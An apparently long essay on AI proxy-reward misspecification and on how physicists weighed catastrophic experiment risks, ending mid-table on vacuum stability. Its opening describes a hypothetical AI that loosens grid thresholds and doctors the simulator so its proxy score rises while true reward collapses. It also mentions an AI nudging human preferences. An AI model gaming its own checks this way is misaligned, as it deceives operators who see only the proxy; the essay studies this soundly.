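The danger in this model comes from the AI's competence. An AI acting at random would almost never loosen the thresholds and then doctor the simulator to match, because that is one plan among an enormous number. A capable AI finds it by searching for whatever scores best. Engineers are more used to machines that do damage by failing to do what they were built for.

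Marklund and colleagues therefore consider holding the AI back. They start from P₀, a random choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment, and let the AI move away from it only gradually. The probability that the AI follows policy π becomes proportional to

P₀(π) × exp(λ × the expected proxy reward of π),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the AI ignores its proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies that score highest.

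They prove that even a very poor proxy can be useful in this way, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give an expected true reward higher than V₀, provided the starting policies have some chance of differing in true reward. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad policy as a good one, so a gentle push towards higher scores leads, on average, to better policies.

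An invented version of the grid shows the whole curve. Suppose 90% of the possible policies achieve nothing in particular and have a true and a proxy reward of 0.5. Nearly all the rest fix real faults and score 0.8 on both. One policy in a million rigs the thresholds and the simulator, and has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
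|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At a pressure of 20 the AI is safe and useful, and it does almost as well as one that always fixes real faults. By 80 it nearly always rigs the grid. An operator who saw only the proxy would notice nothing wrong, because the proxy improves in every row.

The result proves that a good level of pressure exists for a suitable proxy, but it gives the designer no way to find that level. The errors in a real proxy also may not behave like random noise, and could favour bad policies from the start. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during later training, or stop the training early. But a limit tight enough to rule out a doctored simulator might also stop the AI from discovering a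 safe way to repair the oceans, and people want a superintelligence largely because it could do things that they can't.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem about information applies to an AI that receives its objective once, before it learns about the environment, and then maximises that objective. It is unclear whether current systems work this way. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters after training, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective while people use it. It might still behave as if it did, but they leave that question to later research.

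The theorem also covers only rewards that ignore how the AI gets its results. Designers could instead judge its actions directly, by training it to imitate good engineers or by forbidding it to touch the simulator. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological. These objectives require people to know which actions are good. A designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but cannot demonstrate the cure for the AI to copy. Rules about actions would probably work quite well for a power grid, where engineers know most of what an operator must never do. They would work less well for the oceans, because nobody would have thought to forbid a catalyst that did not yet exist.

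The assumption that the proxy is independent of the environment seems too pessimistic for familiar tasks, because designers know a great deal about the world in which their AI will act. If they knew which of the 1,000 boxes would open, they would need only 10 bits. People also form many of their wishes by seeing what is attainable. The assumption is more reasonable for a superintelligence that invents new technology, because its designers would not know what it could bring about.

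The least realistic condition is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An AI that learned it would be terrible to suffocate everyone on a Monday would then have learned nothing about doing so on a Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and the AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound has the same form, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching the most attainable group.

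They argue that this does not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and a group whose outcomes are all attainable in exactly the same environments is no easier to reach than any one of them. This is plausible for small groups but not for large ones. No AI could produce one exact sequence of a year's sensor readings on demand, but a vast number of sequences fit the description "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", and a capable AI could nearly always reach one of them. If that description defines a group, *p* is close to 1, and the 9 billion bits in the earlier calculation shrink to about 9.

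The AI would still have to learn accurately where the edge of the group lies. A grid with loosened thresholds keeps the power on and hurts nobody until it fails, so a slightly wrong idea of safety might include it. An AI that searches for the highest score will tend to find such mistakes. How dangerous a learned objective is therefore depends on how accurate it remains under a powerful search. The theorem does not settle this, because its assumptions exclude most of the AI's ability to generalise.

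### An AI that keeps learning what people want

Marklund and colleagues suggest that catastrophe might be avoidable if the AI can keep updating its proxy reward. The designer could correct the reward while watching what the AI does, and the AI could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or infer people's wishes from its surroundings.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. If the robot might destroy any amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. So the researchers assume that it never wastes resources, and that whatever it takes from an omitted good goes into the goods its proxy counts. People can then guarantee some improvement by always naming in the proxy the features that matter most to them at the margin. In the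 example with two goods, they would name the sea at first and switch the robot off when the split reached 50 to 50, the best possible split. With more goods, the process can stall before it reaches the best state.

The guarantee holds only if people can see all the features they care about, the robot doesn't interfere with their corrections, and it doesn't change the world faster than they can respond. Russell's ocean AI breaks the last condition. The chemical reaction it uses is so fast that people might not notice the missing oxygen until it was too late for a new objective to help.

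Russell's answer is to have the AI hesitate before it acts. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles from *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

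Suppose the AI has found a reaction that would repair the oceans but turn the water brown. It thinks there is a 90% chance that people would not mind and a 10% chance that they would hate it. The plan is worth 10 points in the first case and −50 in the second. The expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an AI that could learn nothing more would go ahead. If it asks first, it can drop the plan when people object, and the expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. It should therefore ask, unless asking reduces the expected value by more than 5 points.

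The same reasoning gives the AI a motive to let people switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch probably knows something about human preferences that the AI doesn't. Russell summarises other work on assistance games, which finds that a robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it does not know. An AI like that would leave the atmosphere alone until it had good reason to think people did not need it.

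This is a better design than a fixed objective, and it would probably have saved the people in Russell's story. But the AI is cautious only while it is uncertain. If it became 99.9% sure that people would not mind brown water, asking would be worth only 0.05 points, and a short delay might lose more than that. The AI might then act without asking, which is sensible if its confidence is justified but dangerous if it has misread the evidence.

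Russell admits that people are easy to misread. A machine that assumed all human behaviour was rational would conclude that someone who made a losing move at chess wanted to lose. People also disagree with one another, and their preferences change. An AI might even learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The formal guarantees also depend on the beliefs the AI starts with. An AI that learns by updating probabilities can never come to believe something that it initially gave a probability of zero. If its designers let it consider many theories of what people want, but none in which people need oxygen, no amount of watching people breathe will teach it that they do. The incomplete list would then be in the AI's starting beliefs instead of its objective. An AI that has learned from human writing knows that people need to breathe, but it is more likely to miss needs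 that nobody has written about because nothing has ever threatened them.

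## How physicists judged experiments that might have destroyed the world

An AI that knew exactly what people wanted could still kill them if it was wrong about physics. Physicists have faced the same danger several times when deciding whether to run an experiment that, according to someone's theory, might end life on Earth. They wanted the world to survive, but their knowledge was incomplete.

### Igniting the atmosphere

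Edward Teller, later the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, raised the first such worry in 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California. He suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make it release nuclear energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, but in very hot air some move fast enough to fuse. Fusion releases energy, which heats the air nearby and makes more nuclei fuse. If every hot region heated the next one enough, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

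*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the design of the bomb, visited the physicist Arthur Compton at his holiday home in Michigan to discuss the worry that a bomb might start a chain reaction in the air's nitrogen. They agreed that the question needed further experiments. In an interview on Web of Stories, Edward Teller recalled that Compton treated the worry as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate place to work. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. But when the Los Alamos team exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

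Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. They compared the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses, mainly through X-rays from electrons. In air this hot, electrons have broken away from their atoms, and they give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes without heating the surrounding air.

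*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, retraces the calculation. The calculation assumes a temperature for the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to the electrons. The electrons warm up until they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which sets the rate of energy loss. The rate of energy gain is the number of fusions per second multiplied by the energy each one releases. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. A reaction can spread only if the safety factor is below 1.

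They chose their assumptions to exaggerate the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei led to fusion, and that every fusion released 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy for single particles), the most the reaction could give. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, and were thousands of times larger at lower temperatures. The smallest safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, was 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees.

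A bomb would also have had to heat enough air, which matters because a margin of 60% seems thin when everyone's life depends on it. The fastest particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres before losing their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region and let it cool. A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres weighs about 930 tonnes and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 100 billion degrees each nucleus carries about 15 MeV, so heating the sphere would take about 6 × 10³² MeV, as much energy as more than 20,000 megatons of TNT. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, roughly a millionth as much. According to the LessWrong essay, only about 1% of the bomb's energy could have heated the air in the necessary way, so it fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

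The 1946 report still left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one it analysed. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. Its abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, rules out the dangerous temperatures only for bombs that do not "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Teller was already hoping to build much larger ones. For those, the report relied on another effect, in which electrons lose still more energy by colliding with light.

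In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that the true rate was lower than the one in the report. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, recalled that nobody told them directly what the measurements were for.

The LessWrong essay argues that the physicists had ruled out the disaster before the test, while Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not call it impossible without data. The essay seems right that the shortfall in energy was too large for any plausible error in the fusion rate to make up. But the physicists made the key measurement several years after the test, which is an odd order when a mistake could kill everyone.

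The most famous number in this story comes from Compton. In a 1959 magazine interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent investigated this claim and points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

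Kent still takes the remark as a sign of how much risk Compton would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A wartime government might well accept that, though the figure leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. This time the physicists were badly wrong. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, they expected the bomb to release five or six megatons, but it released 15, about a thousand times as much as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

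The usual explanation concerns the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). The lithium was meant to produce tritium, a still heavier form that fuses easily with deuterium. Neutrons split one variety of lithium, lithium-6, into tritium and helium, but slow neutrons don't split the other, lithium-7. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6, and the designers expected the rest to be more or less inert.

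But the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases very fast neutrons, which can break up lithium-7 as well. This produces tritium and helium and leaves a neutron to cause another reaction. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive calls the extra fuel a "tritium bonus" and, like many histories of the hydrogen bomb, gives it as the reason for the unexpected yield.

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Bates and Chadwick (2024), conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that that explanation is false. They confirm that the designers knew little about lithium-7. One of the first published measurements of the reaction appeared on the day of the test. It covered only part of the reaction and gave about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern one. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory simulated the bomb with modern programs, lithium-7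 added little to the explosion. They asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to check, and its programs gave similar results. They suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but think that nobody may ever fully establish the cause.

So experts repeated a wrong explanation of a famous mistake for about 70 years. If lithium-7 had been the cause, the easy lesson would have been to measure every reaction in the fuel before using it. Without a known cause, the most anyone can recommend is to allow for a large error of unknown origin.

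The main fault was in what the planners believed, since planners who cared about the islanders and had perfect knowledge would have moved them or tested a smaller bomb. But better motives might have helped a little. The planners were testing a new kind of fuel, and they could have cleared an area large enough for a bomb three times as powerful as they expected. Someone with the same knowledge of physics who put more weight on the islanders' safety would have had more reason to do that.

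### Strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, recounts the physicist Frank Wilczek's reply in the magazine. Wilczek wrote that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might produce strangelets.

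The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter consist of two kinds of smaller particle, up quarks and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. In some theories strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, so an atomic nucleus that merged with a strangelet would turn into strange matter and release energy. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract them and could grow until it had converted the whole Earth.

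Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his reply alarmed newspapers around the world. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that Wilczek was one of the four physicists Brookhaven's director asked for a safety report. The others were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss.

Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for RHIC to destroy the Earth in this way:

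- Stable strange matter exists.
- Negatively charged strangelets can last long enough to matter.
- The collisions at RHIC can produce them.
- A strangelet can survive the impacts that slow it down inside ordinary matter.
- It then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Most physicists find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. Kent thinks that if those three were true, the last two would be plausible too. The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all the proposed disasters. But strange matter is complicated, and different models of it give very different predictions, so the committee also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

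### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can produce. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Physicists argued that if such collisions could destroy a planet, they would have done so long ago.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983 for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would destroy everything in its path. They showed that natural collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us were much more likely to have triggered it already than any foreseeable collider was to trigger it. Brookhaven's committee applied the same reasoning to strangelets, using the Moon as evidence. The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and it has survived for 4.5 billion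 years.

The argument has a gap, because collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest in lunar rock, the debris keeps moving at close to the speed of light. In a collider, two nuclei of equal speed meet head-on, so their momentum cancels and some of the debris may hardly move. A fast strangelet might break up as it passed through the lunar rock, while a slow one from a collider might settle into the Earth and grow. The Moon could therefore have survived even if RHIC was dangerous.

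Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. Cosmic rays sometimes collide in open space, and some of these collisions leave slow debris. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets further, and gas clouds would eventually carry them into newly forming stars. A dangerous strangelet would then convert its star and make it explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. From this limit, they estimated that the chance of disaster was less than 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

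Dar and colleagues admitted someone could always invent a hypothesis to avoid this argument's conclusion. For example, strangelets might stop growing at about the mass of the Earth. Every star could then contain a strange core as heavy as our planet, and "it would not be easy to tell". They thought such a coincidence extremely unlikely and declared RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

### Only survivors can ask

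*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes a different weakness in arguments from survival. Suppose that catastrophes destroy 999 out of every 1,000 inhabited planets. People on the surviving planet look back on billions of peaceful years and conclude that catastrophes are rare. They could not have observed anything else, because destroyed planets have no observers.

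This bias is strongest for vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and kill observers almost as soon as they could see it coming. The evidence on strangelets is better because astronomers can see billions of other stars, and would still be here to look even if some of those stars had been destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the bias by using the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that a catastrophe wipes out a given region of space once every billion years on average. The chance that the region lasts an extra 2 billion years is then e⁻², or about 14%, and the chance that it lasts an extra 5 billion is less than 1%. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late, so such catastrophes must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the natural rate at less than one per billion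 years, with 99.9% confidence. Because the relevant collisions happen much more often in nature than in a collider, they calculated an upper limit of one in a trillion per year for the risk from accelerators.

A reply from the same month, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, argues that they made a fundamental error. If a catastrophe can strike only planets that already exist, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.5 billion years as one that forms early, so the date of the Earth's formation can't be used to estimate the rate of catastrophes. The method works only for a catastrophe that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay would do this, because it would destroy the gas from which later planets form. The objection seems right for strangelets that destroy planets one at a time, since they wouldn't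 stop new planets from forming.

### How small a risk is small enough

Even if all these limits were correct, someone had to decide whether they were low enough. Kent multiplied each limit by the roughly 6 billion people then alive to get the expected number of deaths. The table gives the limits for RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Limit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
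| Committee's first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Committee's revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Committee's revised version, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

Until 2015, Kent's own paper gave the second limit as 2 in 100,000, or 120,000 expected deaths. A reader named Eric Johnson queried this figure, and Kent found that it was double the correct one.

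These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk is zero if current theory is right. Kent argues that people can rely on a limit alone only if they would be willing to run the experiment with the risk actually at that limit. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Yet the first version of the committee's report called a limit of 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

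Kent later guessed how four able physicists could have written that. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero, so the fact that it did survive looks overwhelmingly reassuring. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of killer strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but is almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

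After Kent complained, the committee removed its reassuring remarks and said it would not decide what level of risk was acceptable. It maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient by themselves. Kent objects that the government had partly relied on the original version when it allowed RHIC to start, and that Brookhaven did not ask the government to reconsider.

Kent looked for a better standard in British rules on nuclear waste, which require efforts to reduce the risk until the yearly chance of seriously harming a small group of people is less than one in a million. If that group has about five members, the same standard applied to 6 billion people allows a yearly risk of about 10⁻¹⁵. Including the 10¹⁷ people who might live during the Earth's next billion years would lower the limit to 10⁻²².

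Several people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, discussed a much looser test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. The chance of a large asteroid wiping out humanity might be roughly one in a billion per year. Kent finds this test unconvincing, since the fact that everyone will die of something doesn't give a company the right to kill 10,000 people a year. Other critics say that Kent's standard would stop many things besides colliders, and that it ignores the benefits of research. Kent partly accepts the point about benefits, but replies that a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible.

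Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors and the leader of CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. This looks like a disagreement about values, because he and Kent could have accepted the same limit on the probability and still disagreed about whether to switch on the machine. More knowledge of strangelets would have made that disagreement irrelevant. Without it, the decision depended on how much weight the people in charge gave to a remote chance of killing everyone. Those people all had an interest in the experiment, and Kent wanted experts with no such interest to take part and to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand.

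### When the safety argument is itself mistaken

All the figures in the table depend on the reasoning behind them being correct. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows if that reasoning might be wrong. In their notation, X means the catastrophe happens and A means the safety argument is sound.

The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one. These possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

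P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term of the sum includes the argument error, the chance that the argument is mistaken.

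Suppose that a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The table varies the numbers and takes a world population of 6.5 billion.

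| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 650 million |

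In the second row, the same argument produces a far lower figure, but the total hardly changes. The third row adds a second, independent argument that is as reliable as the first, so both fail together only once in a million times. This reduces the expected deaths from 6,500 to 13. In the last row, the calculated risk is so large that the chance of an error in the argument makes no practical difference.

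The chance that a scientific argument contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were examined as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on the doses. Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is over a million times the yearly risk they calculated.

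Flaws can occur at three levels. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it, so the background theory was inadequate. A model may also leave out something that the theory includes, and a calculation may simply contain a slip. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. All three levels have to be sound, so the chance that an argument is sound is the product

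P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation).

In a paper about hidden errors, Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as their example of a bad model and attribute most of the explosion to lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick's later simulations contradict this. The error hardly affects the paper's conclusion, since the prediction for Bravo was wrong whatever the reason.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word.

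That last probability matters most, and nobody knows how to measure it. There is some reason to think it is very low, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivor bias in its safety case, and correcting the bias did not make the machine look dangerous. But the record cannot include a mistake that destroyed the world, because nobody would have survived to record it. Bravo is useful evidence because its mistake had serious consequences but was small enough in scale to leave witnesses.

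CERN's safety case for the LHC was less vulnerable to error than a single calculation would have been. The main public fear was that the machine would make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which has three layers of argument. Theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, they should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured any that cosmic rays made, and it has survived. If they lose their charge as well, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast ones. Astronomers still observe these stars.

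Each layer of argument is a backup in case the previous one fails, but the layers do not fail independently. Kent points out that the astronomical limits for RHIC also rest on theory, so a surprise in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate groups repeat the calculations, and having one team argue that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally.

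Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that nobody knows of any way in which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. The risk from strangelets doesn't cancel, because physicists had described a mechanism, however improbable, that operates only if someone runs the collider.

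### Whether to stop doing new physics

*Should We Ban Physics?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses a policy that somebody proposed at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky thought it amounted to forbidding every experiment that creates a new physical situation. Scientists could weigh a rock but not purify radium, and they could X-ray the rock only if they showed that exactly similar X-rays hit rocks all the time. The LHC would be illegal because its collisions are similar, but not identical, to those of cosmic rays. The person who proposed the policy did not agree that it went so far.

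Marie Curie died of aplastic anaemia, which Yudkowsky attributes to the radioactive substances she had learned to isolate. She could not have known the danger, and could have avoided it only by staying away from anything new out of fear. But radiation therapy has since saved many lives. A ban would also have prevented not just one experiment but physics as a whole, and with it the Industrial Revolution.

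Yudkowsky then makes the best case he can for the other side. He imagines that every possible universe exists, each with its own laws of nature. In some of them, a species mixes two substances for the first time and destroys its atmosphere. Some species forbid new experiments until they have made themselves intelligent enough to reason without errors, and others go ahead. He thinks it is unclear which group would survive more often. People now know that chemistry experiments do not easily destroy our world, but they learned it by doing them.

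The essay ends by asking whether, on average, a species should stop doing novel physics experiments between inventing the transistor and building AI. One reader replied that if Yudkowsky was right about AI, building a new kind of AI was much more dangerous than any collider. Another tried to calculate an acceptable risk for the LHC by assuming that all future science was worth a 10% chance of destroying the world, that physics was a tenth of science, and that the LHC was a hundredth of physics. The result was a risk of 1 in 10,000. A third objected that a hundredth of the knowledge isn't necessarily worth a hundredth as much.

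If the LHC runs for ten years, that threshold is about 10 billion times as high as the one Kent derived from the rules on nuclear waste. Both calculations are reasonable on their own terms, which suggests there was little agreement about how much risk a laboratory may impose on everyone else. Kent's practical proposal was much milder than a ban. Brookhaven could have paid for more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments before using RHIC at full power, which would have delayed the collider by a few years.

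## An AI that explores unknown physics

Suppose people ask a superintelligent AI to find out how the universe works. It soon explains everything that existing telescopes and colliders can show. To learn more, it has to create conditions that have never occurred in nature. An AI with some other goal could also need to create such conditions. For instance, it might look for a new source of energy to run more computers.

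*An AGI's repugnant physics experiment*, a short story on LessWrong, imagines a powerful AI that notices a few odd cases in physics that hint at a way to expand far beyond the known universe. The chance is small but the gain would be enormous, so the AI uses all the resources in the universe to improve its model of fundamental physics. The experiments could also go wrong. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a 2002 guide to research on the far future of the universe, discusses the idea that intelligent communities might trigger vacuum decay, "presumably unwittingly", through experiments at very high energies.

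Physicists could defend their colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years. Nobody can defend an experiment that way if nothing like it has ever happened in nature. Whether even a careful AI could avoid an accident might then depend on unknown details of physics. Some dangerous processes might give a warning, such as a faint effect at low energies, so an AI that increased the energy slowly could stop in time. Others might start suddenly at some threshold, and the AI could avoid those only if its theory predicted the threshold.

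### The false vacuum

Vacuum decay is the best-studied danger of this sort, because physicists can describe it with existing theory. In modern physics, fields such as the electromagnetic field fill all of space, and particles are small disturbances in them. A vacuum is a region with no particles, where the fields have settled into a low-energy state.

One of these fields, the Higgs field, gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares it to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. A boulder pushed a little way up the slope rolls back down. But there may be a lower valley farther out, where the Higgs field would be stronger. If so, our vacuum is a "false vacuum". It is metastable, which means it survives small disturbances even though a lower-energy state exists.

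A ridge separates the two valleys, and the field would cross it in one small region first, forming a bubble of the new vacuum. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 online essay, compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The gas would have less energy outside the liquid, but forming a bubble's surface takes energy. Small bubbles have a lot of surface for their volume, so they shrink and dissolve, while large ones grow.

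For a bubble of radius *R* with a thin wall, the energy is

E(*R*) = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε,

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of wall area and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases. The total rises until *R* reaches the critical radius, 2σ/ε, and then falls. A bubble with half the critical radius costs half as much energy as a critical one. At one and a half times the critical radius, the energy released has paid for the wall, and at twice the critical radius there is a surplus of four times the energy that it took to get over the ridge. The Higgs field does not really form thin walls, but the same competition between surface and volume decides whether a bubble grows.

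The surplus energy would drive the wall outwards at nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses and ordinary chemistry would be impossible.

Quantum mechanics allows the field to pass through the ridge spontaneously, even without enough energy to climb over it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024), this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, but the expected wait is still extremely long. An AI would add to the risk only if it could push the field over the ridge.

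### What the top quark implies

Whether the lower valley exists depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The top quark interacts with the Higgs field more strongly than any other particle, and this interaction lowers the field's energy when the field is very strong. Physicists have never produced a field that strong, so they extrapolate from the Standard Model, their best theory of the known particles and forces except gravity.

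*Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) estimates that the Standard Model's energy curve becomes unstable near 10¹⁰ GeV. A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is about the energy contained in the mass of one proton, and collisions at the LHC reach about 13,600 GeV. For the vacuum to be completely stable, the top quark's mass must be below about 171.53 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.42 GeV. The table compares three results with that limit and gives each gap in standard deviations, based on the combined uncertainties.

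| Source of the estimate | Mass of the top quark (GeV) | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
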